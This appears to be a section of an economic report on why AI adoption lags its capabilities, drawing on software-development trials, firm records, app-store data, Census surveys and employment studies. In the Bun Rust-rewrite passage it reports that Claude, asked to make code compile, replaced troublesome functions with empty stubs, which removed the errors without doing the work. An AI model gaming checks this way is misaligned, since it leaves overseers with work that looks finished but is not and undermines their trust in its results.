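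### Would firms hire AI if it could do the job?

Dwarkesh Patel's objection to the deployment lag, described earlier, is that firms would adopt AI as readily as they hire people if it could do the job. In his interview with Dario Amodei, he supports this with his experience of trying for years to build AI tools for his podcast. Choosing the best clips from a transcript should suit a language model, since it requires only reading and writing. But the models do perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he still pays people to do it because they get better with feedback. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he wants an AI to have the skill they have after six months.

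A model could beat experienced professionals on GDPval nearly every time and still be worth less to Patel than an editor who knows the show. GDPval's tasks start from scratch and include all the necessary information, so knowing how a particular employer works gives no advantage.

Amodei thinks reading can replace much of this learning. A model can take in about a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. In programming, he says, a model that reads a company's existing code picks up what a new employee might need six months to learn. He adds that customers rarely complain that Claude Code hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei also thinks researchers may well solve continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning on the job, within a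 year or two. He believes AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without it.

Amodei also argues that even good products spread at a limited speed. A large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve Claude Code, its leaders have to decide it is worth, say, $50 million, and somebody has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. He says that many firms now shorten their usual purchasing process for it, but that it still takes time.

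Amodei and Patel disagree less than they seem to. Amodei says that today's systems are not the "country of geniuses" he expects, and that everyone in the industry would know if they were. Patel accepts that deployment might cause "a slight slowdown". They disagree about whether reading can substitute for months of experience, and about how long the remaining delay would be once AI could do the whole job.

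They also explain the success of AI coding differently. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei said that its rapid growth is "a statement about societal diffusion", while Patel credits the written record programmers leave. Insurance claims could help decide between these explanations, because insurers keep detailed files but are slow to adopt new tools. If Patel is right, AI should do well on claims wherever an insurer lets it read the files. If it does well there and most insurers still don't use it, that would favour Amodei's explanation.

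Patel's comparison with hiring is weaker for an AI that can do only part of a job. A new employee steps into a job that the firm designed for a person, with a login, a manager and colleagues who know what to expect. An AI that could do everything a person does might step into the same job, but one that does 80% of the tasks well and gets others confidently wrong doesn't fit any existing job. Somebody has to decide which tasks to give the AI and arrange for checks, and this slow reorganisation is what people mean by a deployment lag. The lag is therefore partly caused by missing ability. If so, it should shrink as AI fills in the gaps, and L′ in the earlier model would be negative.

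### Which results still count

Some of the obstacles discussed in the interview have shrunk since early 2026. Amodei put the best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, at 65 to 70%. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on a checked version of that test in April. Patel said that models get worse when they have to consider very long texts. On a test of finding particular items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have largely overcome this problem when finding items, but a video editor also needs to judge which items matter.

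Other weaknesses have hardly changed. Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts at GDP.pdf in September, and the best model in late November did so on 33.4%, although several companies had released new models in between. If firms don't use AI on long documents because models lack this kind of ability, that autumn's releases gave them little reason to start.

Learning on the job is the hardest of these abilities to judge because most tests present each task separately. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), released in October, gives agents a series of connected professional assignments in which experience from earlier ones can help with later ones. Strong results on such a test would be much stronger evidence against Patel's view than a few more points on GDPval.

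For short tasks with complete instructions, the evidence now favours Amodei. By spring 2026 the best models had matched professionals on most of these tasks, and if firms still don't use AI for them, the reason is more likely to be the need for checking, approval and reorganisation than the models' lack of skill. But these models are less than a year old, so weak economic figures from before 2026 are not evidence of a long lag between ability and use. Patel's argument is stronger for whole projects and for documents that a single error would spoil. AI can't yet do this work reliably, so the deployment lag has mostly not begun.

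## Software development: more code, fewer extra products

In most occupations, AI's economic effect could be small because few people use it for much of their work, but that explanation is weakest for software developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 90% of developers used AI in 2025 and more than 70% used it every day in 2026.

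AI is unusually easy to deploy in software development. Programs are already text on a computer, so nobody has to digitise records first. Most serious projects have automated tests, small programs that show within minutes whether a change has broken something. An insurer, by comparison, may need months to discover that it settled a claim wrongly. Developers also know enough about software to install an AI tool themselves and recognise many of its mistakes. They keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change.

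### From slower to probably faster

The 19% slowdown among experienced programmers, mentioned earlier, comes from a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools. METR paid developers to work on their own open-source projects (software that anyone may use and change) and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The slowdown's confidence interval is 2% to 39%.

METR (2026) has since published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI than without it, and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

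METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, so the trial lost the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025.

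The ten returning developers are a useful test of the deployment lag because they were working on their own projects, with few managers to persuade or company procedures to redesign. They could use AI in early 2025, but it apparently slowed them down. If they went from 19% slower to 18% faster within a year, the most likely reason is better tools, perhaps helped by practice. In that case, the earlier slowdown was mostly due to the AI's limited ability.

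Working faster also doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR suspects that people take on some tasks because AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs because it no longer takes days.

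Even the lower figures may be too high. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

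### A firm that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told several hundred engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before the author merges it into the product. He et al. obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

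| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but only in the tenth month. Some of the increase might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compare each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month, they estimate a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues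 think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The developers do not seem to have gamed the target. The typical pull request grew, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces to raise the count would have shrunk it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer rose at least as fast as the total.

Review became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but problems that take years to emerge, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify, would not show up in this measure.

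Few firms are likely to match even the cautious estimate. The firm studied put no limit on spending, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. AI also helped much less with older code. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain might be due to chance. Many banks and insurers depend on programs written long before 2022. The study by He and colleagues also did not measure what the additional code achieved for customers.

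### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gain closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, and compared each new user of an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They chose developers from a year earlier because many of the new users' contemporaries may use AI without leaving a public trace.

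The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task alone. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure of output | Supervised agents only | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 187% | 290% |
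| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 26% | 50% |
| Releases of finished versions | 20% | 30% |

The 180% and 30% figures, which are often quoted together, are not quite comparable. The last column adds up separate estimates for each generation, and autonomous agents count towards commits but not towards releases, which they can't publish themselves. The figures for supervised agents are easier to compare, and they also show most of the gain disappearing between writing code and releasing a product.

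Some of the increase in activity may come from timing, because people tend to try new tools when they are starting a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a widely used tool that doesn't rely on AI, and found that its new users made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if timing explained all of that increase, most of the 109% increase for supervised agents would remain. The figures for releases are less certain because they cover only public projects and the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adoption.

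The share of code that AI writes, which Google and Anthropic publish for their own engineers, is an even poorer guide to output, because AI-written code can mainly replace code that people would have written anyway. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (short blocks of code) in the programming language Python, and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to the summary that accompanies their published data, this raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

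### One fast step in a chain

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the shrinkage. If coding takes a share p of the time needed to ship a product, and AI makes it s times as fast, the new total as a fraction of the old is

(1 − p) + p/s.

If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes five times as fast, total time falls to 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 of what it was. Coding time falls by 80%, but total time falls by only 24%. The same staff can then ship 1/0.76 = 1.32 times as many products. If coding took no time, they could ship 1.43 times as many as before, so a perfect coding tool would add little to one that is already five times as fast as a person.

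The extra 32% also depends on moving people to other work. In a team of ten, three people might write code while seven design, review and test it. If the seven are already fully occupied, faster coding doesn't increase the number of finished products, and unreviewed code piles up. The team gains its 32% only when most of the coders move to the other jobs, leaving less than one full-time position for coding. Until then, the missing output is a delay that reorganisation can remove. Reorganisation cannot raise the 43% ceiling, however, unless the other steps also become faster. If AI also halved the time for design, review and testing, total time would fall to 0.41 of the original and the team could ship 2.4 times as many products.

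Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the work of reviewing and assembling it. If code and human effort have equal weight at some stage and the human effort stays fixed, A times as much code raises the output of that stage by a factor of

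(½ + ½ · A^(−3))^(−1/3).

Twice as much code then gives 21% more output. Five times as much gives 26%, and so does an unlimited amount, to the nearest percent. The equal weights are chosen for illustration, but the exponents follow from the estimate of 0.25. Like the example of the team that does not reassign its coders, this calculation assumes that people stay at the same stage. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would in practice shift their effort between stages.

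### Better models or more practice?

The ten months the software company needed look like a deployment lag. He and colleagues found that developers produced 1.51 times as much three months after adopting AI, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. The change at the announcement date was small. This pattern would fit a workforce gradually learning to use a tool it already had.

But the tool changed during those months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and many users regarded both as large advances. He and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice and could not. When they added an invented August 2025 release to their statistical model, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

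Demirer and colleagues have better evidence on this point. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits stabilized under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. People who adopted GitHub's autocomplete tool in mid-2022 used essentially the same model for the rest of that year, and their gain didn't grow after the initial burst of activity. If practice were the main cause, their output should have kept rising too.

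The comparison is imperfect because accepting a suggested line takes less learning than delegating work to an agent. Still, it suggests that much of the growth came from better models, and that developers who already used Claude Code benefited soon after each release. If so, the company spent part of its ten months waiting for abilities that didn't exist when it set the target. A firm that adopted AI today might reach the target sooner, though it would still have to work out how to handle reviews.

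### Eleven days for a year's work

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, which runs programs written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 copies of Claude, working at the same time under his supervision, translated 535,496 lines of code. He merged the new version 11 days after starting, once it had passed every test. At list prices the model would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

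Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released. But outsiders can check much of his account. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, inspected his copy of Claude Code in July and found signs that it ran on the new version of Bun.

The project suited AI unusually well. The old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, so nobody needed to ask users what they wanted. Bun's tests, which included more than a million individual checks, were in a third language and worked unchanged on both versions. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a program a computer can run, produced a list of about 16,000 errors that Sumner could divide among the copies of Claude. Whenever one copy wrote code, at least two others searched it for faults.

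He still had to correct the process several times. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty ones, which removed the errors without doing the work. Claude stopped doing this after he changed the instructions. Users later found that the translation had broken 19 things that used to work, and the team has since fixed them all.

The coding took less time than the work that followed. After the merge on 14 May, the team carried out 11 rounds of security review and made many other improvements. Claude Code began using the new version on 17 June. On 19 July, 66 days after the merge, Willison noted that Bun's latest official release was still the Zig version, although anyone could install a preview of the new one. If a translation by hand would have needed the same time after merging, AI made the whole process up to an official release at most 5.6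 times as fast (431 days against 77), compared with 33 times for the coding alone.

For its users, Bun does the same things as before, but it runs 2 to 5% faster and has 128 fewer known bugs. Sumner reports that among Claude Code's users "barely anyone noticed" the change. This gain wouldn't show up in a count of new products. Most software projects are harder to hand over to AI than this one, because they start without an exact description of what the finished program should do.

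### When users do not want more apps

A release has economic value only if somebody uses it. Demirer and colleagues collected data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge up to May 2026. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps released has risen sharply at Apple and Chrome and more mildly at Google Play, but has changed little at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, inferred from downloads or the number of ratings, did not rise in any of the four.

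More apps could still make people better off, even without raising total use, if each person found one that suited them better. For example, someone might replace a clumsy budgeting app with a good one. Demirer and colleagues find little support for this, because a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether these apps are poor or whether people haven't found them yet.

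If users are slow to discover new apps, those from 2025 should keep gaining users well after their first three months, and the missing benefit is only delayed. If the apps are poor, better models or more careful developers may help, but waiting won't. Even good apps compete for limited attention. A person with one bank account doesn't need four banking apps, however cheap they become to write, so demand may put a lasting limit on much consumer software, one that reorganising software companies wouldn't remove.

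Business software may be less constrained by the need to find an audience. An insurer that has wanted a better claims system for ten years only has to get its own staff to use it. App stores do not record such systems, and Demirer and colleagues say their data leave out software that firms buy or build for internal use. Any benefit should eventually appear as lower costs or higher output at the firms that use the software, which may be in insurance or retail rather than the software industry.

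## American firms and workers: from possible use to measured results

A firm that gets better software, or uses AI to draft its contracts, should eventually have lower costs or higher output. To see whether this has happened across the American economy, we can look in turn at which tasks AI could do, which tasks people use it for, which firms use it, which firms profit from it, and how jobs and productivity have changed. Surveys and statistics now cover each of these steps, but seldom for the same workers or tasks.

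### What AI could do and what people use it for

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, introduced a measure called observed exposure, which compares the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people use Claude at work. They start from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of about 800 American occupations, and give each task a rating that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. The rating is 1 if a language model alone could make the task at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average of these ratings, weighted by the time each task takes.

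A task counts toward observed exposure only if a model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if a person does it with Claude's help. The table applies a simplified version of this measure to a hypothetical claims assessor.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Use of Claude | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure |
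|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assessments | 40% | 1 | Automatic | 40% | 40% |
| Writing to customers | 20% | 1 | As an assistant | 20% | 10% |
| Looking up past claims | 20% | 0.5 | None | 10% | 0% |
| Inspecting damage | 20% | 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 70% | 50% |

Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33% for computer and mathematical occupations. Thirty percent of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure.

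The difference between 94% and 33% overstates how much more work AI could take over if people used it more. The ratings measure whether a model could speed up a task, not whether it could do the task alone. If programmers did 94% of their work twice as fast, they would still need 53% of the original time. The observed figure is also lower because assisted work counts for only half. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would be only 50%. Anthropic's data also leave out use of ChatGPT, Gemini and other companies' models.

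In another respect the 33% may be too high, because a task counts once people's use of Claude for it passes a minimum, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, but that doesn't mean Claude does three quarters of the country's programming.

The usage data partly support the ratings. Tasks rated 1 account for 68% of Claude's use and tasks rated 0 for only 3%, so Eloundou and colleagues were mostly right about where people would find language models useful. It is harder to know whether they were right about the tasks for which nobody uses Claude. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory agree with the rating of 1 for authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, but they have not seen Claude do this. Possible explanations include the law, the software that doctors use, the need for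 a human check and the use of a rival product.

The ratings also date from a time when models were much weaker. If observed exposure rises after a better model comes out, people may be using a new ability, or they may have started using one that earlier models already had. Because the ratings stay fixed while models improve, the measured gap could even close while unused ability grows.

### Heavy users and typical users

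OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares the company's customers with each other to find unused AI ability. It concentrates on ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all have access to the same reasoning models and tools, and counts the reasoning tokens they use, which are the pieces of text a model generates while it works out an answer. Heavy users (at the 95th percentile) use seven times as many as the median user. They use almost three times as many per message, so they ask harder questions and also send roughly two and a half times as many messages. Even among people who use ChatGPT every month through an employer's Enterprise plan, 19% have never tried its data analysis and 14% have never used reasoning.

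These figures measure differences between customers, not the gap between AI's ability and its use. If everyone used ten times as much reasoning, heavy users would still use seven times as much as typical ones. A tax lawyer's use could also be seven times that of someone who plans family dinners, even if both got everything they needed. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. A count of tokens measures neither, and OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits AI would probably use more features and save more time anyway.

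OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since its remedy is for people and governments to use more AI. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes this point and adds that people who never use data analysis may have no data to analyse. It also argues that OpenAI doesn't consider whether AI is ready for all the uses the company recommends.

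The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, reads similar facts as a sign of weak demand. According to OpenAI, 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of less than three a day. Evans argues that a product can't have changed people's lives if they have no use for it on an average day. To him, talk of a "capability gap" seems like a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly fit what customers want. A better model might help, but he thinks it at least as likely that people don't know what to type into an empty box, or that a chatbot is the wrong product for their needs.

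If Evans is right, more time or a better model will not necessarily increase use, because someone has to build the right product around the model, as Anthropic did for programmers with Claude Code. His argument is more convincing for consumers than for businesses, because Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, explains business use differently. She left a meeting of finance chiefs at Davos convinced that they believe in AI, and that deployment depends on returns, clean data and simpler systems, according to *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026). Her point about returns is compatible with Evans's argument, since a firm that sees no return from AI may be right that there is none.

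### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and the share of firms that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began to ask about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers activities such as marketing and bookkeeping. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the answers from before and after the change. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. The broader question probably explains most of that jump, so the two series can't be joined.

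On the broader question, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach half by about autumn 2029. But adoption rarely follows a straight line, and a firm counts as a user even if it has only used ChatGPT to write one advertisement.

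The question changed again on 19 October, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering yes then fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share that didn't know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in uncertainty. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27% to 28%, so the overall fall isn't evidence that firms are giving up AI.

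Other surveys give much higher numbers, partly because they count different things. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports both measures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals and one of senior managers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a separate household survey, and Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

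| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Workers at those firms | 32% |
| Allen, survey of individuals | People who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, household survey | Workers who have used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% |
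| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms that actively use AI, in four countries | 69% |
| Allen, survey of senior managers | Workers at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

All these figures are from November 2025 to March 2026, so growth explains little of the difference. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, still well short of 78%. The rest of the gap must come from who answers and how they understand the question. Some owners may not know what their staff do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers use AI in their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without formal adoption by the firm. Depending on the figure used, a forecaster could therefore conclude that "wide use" has already arrived or is years away.

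Recent figures suggest that firms start using AI within months of planning to. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and the adoption rate at the end of June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026). TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper with a similar result. In late 2025, over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. These are totals, so the firms that expected to use AI may not be the ones that did. Earlier expectations were less accurate. In 2023, firms expected the number of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

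Using AI throughout a business is taking longer than adopting it. Among the firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% use it only to assist people with their tasks. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 businesses whose owners had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. The share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are probably keener on new tools than most, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. Among the owners who used AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% to 42% over the same two years, while the share using it to write marketing material fell. Better models may be part of the reason,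 because an error in a budget does more harm than an awkward sentence in an advertisement.

### From use to profit

McKinsey's 2026 survey has the least encouraging result for firms. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising businesses, so it benefits if firms conclude that buying AI is not enough.

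Profit is also a doubtful measure of economic effect. Suppose AI cuts the cost of settling a claim by $100 at every insurer, and competition forces them all to lower premiums by the same amount. Customers gain the $100 and the country produces the same insurance with less labour, but no insurer reports higher profits. A yes-or-no question can also miss growth, because if the 37% gained twice as much this year as last year, the figure would stay the same.

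In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. ChatGPT was new at the start of that period, and for most of it AI was too unreliable to save professionals much work once they had checked its output. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, with output 0.8% higher and employment 0.7% lower. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people.

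Interviews help explain why AI use so often has no measurable result. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Nathan Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory spoke to people at 58 American companies that use Claude, from dental practices to investment funds. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), employees at these firms became responsible for whole processes. Software developers, for example, also helped design the product and talked to customers.

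Automation ordered by managers often stalled because it needed the knowledge of experienced staff, who were reluctant to build their own replacements. A better model would not remove this obstacle and might make it worse. Some firms had bought AI software that newer models surpassed within months, so they had to choose again, while firms that had bought nothing lost no money by waiting. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, and Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*, points out that the sample excludes firms that had given up on Claude. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the obstacles firms face than of how often they succeed.

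The Census data fit the idea that deeper use matters more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that use AI in more functions and tasks, and invest more in it, also perform better commercially. But well-run firms probably find it easier both to make money and to introduce AI, so the correlation doesn't show whether deeper use improves performance.

### Jobs that firms do not fill

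Few American firms have dismissed people because of AI. In the Census data, only 2% of firms reported a fall in employment. Of the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed, two had eliminated a job entirely, but two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. One interviewee said their firm buys AI tokens instead of hiring.

Reduced hiring is hard to see in employment statistics. Suppose an insurer with 100 employees would have grown to 120 in two years, but AI lets it handle the extra claims with the same staff. Nobody loses a job, and we could count the 20 jobs that were never created only if we knew how many people the firm would have hired without AI.

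Massenkoff and McCrory compared the unemployment rate of the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with that of workers with none. The gap between the two rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. If the exposed quarter contains about 40 million people, 400,000 of them could lose their jobs without the method reliably detecting it. It would detect a rise in their unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, so the result rules out a white-collar recession of that size.

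A hiring slowdown should affect young workers first, because many are still looking for their first job. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 6 to 16% in occupations exposed to AI. They attributed this mainly to reduced hiring. In an August 2026 update, they reported that this age group's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of peers.

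Massenkoff and McCrory find a similar pattern in a different survey. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young people start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, while the rate for workers over 25 has not fallen. The drop among young people is barely statistically significant. Some of those who weren't hired may also have stayed in their old jobs, found work in other occupations or gone back to university.

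Exposed occupations differ from the rest in ways unrelated to AI. Before ChatGPT, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Many exposed jobs can also be done from home. If managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, the spread of remote work could reduce junior hiring in these jobs. That loss would then look like an effect of AI in a comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs.

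The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. In Massenkoff and McCrory's data, hiring of young people into exposed jobs visibly diverges from other hiring in 2024. But OpenAI's models did not become good enough to save a professional time on GDPval's tasks, after checking and redoing failures, until 2025. A decline that began in 2024 therefore came too early for AI to be its main cause, unless employers held back on hiring because they expected better AI or had found simpler uses for it, such as answering customers' questions. The case for AI as the cause would be stronger if the decline deepened as the models improved, and the latest ADP figure suggests that it did.

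Evidence from abroad is no clearer. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports effects below 1% in Denmark. Danish employers could use the same models as American ones, so such small effects there make it less likely that AI alone explains the American decline. But Danish firms may have used the models less.

The clearest losses are among freelancers and contractors. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online labour markets fell by 20 to 50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. According to Qubit, nine of Anthropic's 58 companies had cut back on contractors, including a financial firm that let go well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. A firm that sends work to an outsider has already described the task, prepared the files and decided how to check the result. Replacing that outsider with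 AI takes little reorganisation, and the firm has no employee to dismiss. The deployment-lag explanation would predict this, since the effect came first where firms had to change least. The losses also fit the rival explanation, because AI does best at self-contained tasks with full instructions.

### Saved hours and national output

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed experiments on AI and found productivity gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments, which take place in ordinary workplaces. Over 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks, so these numbers don't apply to a whole job.

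The national effect also depends on how many hours people spend using AI. Suppose every American worker used it as much as the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and produced 25% more in that time. Total output per hour would rise by

(1.5 × 0.25) / 40 ≈ 0.9%.

Workers' own reports suggest a similar figure. The U.S. Census Bureau found that, among workers who had used AI in the previous week, a quarter had saved less than an hour and 31% had saved one to two hours. If 41% of workers use AI and save an average of an hour and a half each week, the total saving is about 1.5% of all working time. Over the three years since ChatGPT became popular, either figure comes to between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points a year. The executives' forecast for the next three years is also just under 0.5 points a year.

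Saved time raises output only if people use it to produce more. One manager in Anthropic's interviews complained that employees used the ten hours a week they saved to walk their dogs. Those employees are better off, but their firm's productivity has not changed. If employees hide the time they save, surveys of workers will show a gain that executives can't see, which may be one reason so many executives report no effect.

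An extra 0.3 to 0.5 points a year would matter a great deal over a decade, but in official statistics it would be hard to separate from the effects of other causes. In Sytsma's breakdown of American productivity growth since 2023, the main change was a larger contribution from new equipment. Much of that equipment may be for data centres, and building them would raise investment even if no customer had yet benefited from AI.

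### Two dates for the same work

None of these series alone can measure a deployment lag, which requires a start date and an end date for the same kind of work. The Census series doesn't give the start date. Observed exposure uses a list of possible tasks from 2023, but the ratings don't establish when a model could do each task reliably. The employment data show a change but not which ability, if any, caused it.

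Suppose the share of insurers that use AI to draft assessments rises by eight percentage points a year. The software may have been good enough for all of them since 2025, with most slow to adopt it. In that case, the lag for an insurer that starts in 2030 is five years. Alternatively, each year's software may be the first that can handle the claims of another 8% of insurers, which adopt it immediately, so the lag is close to zero. Both cases produce the same adoption curve. They also produce the same difference between heavy and light users if the early adopters have the simplest claims.

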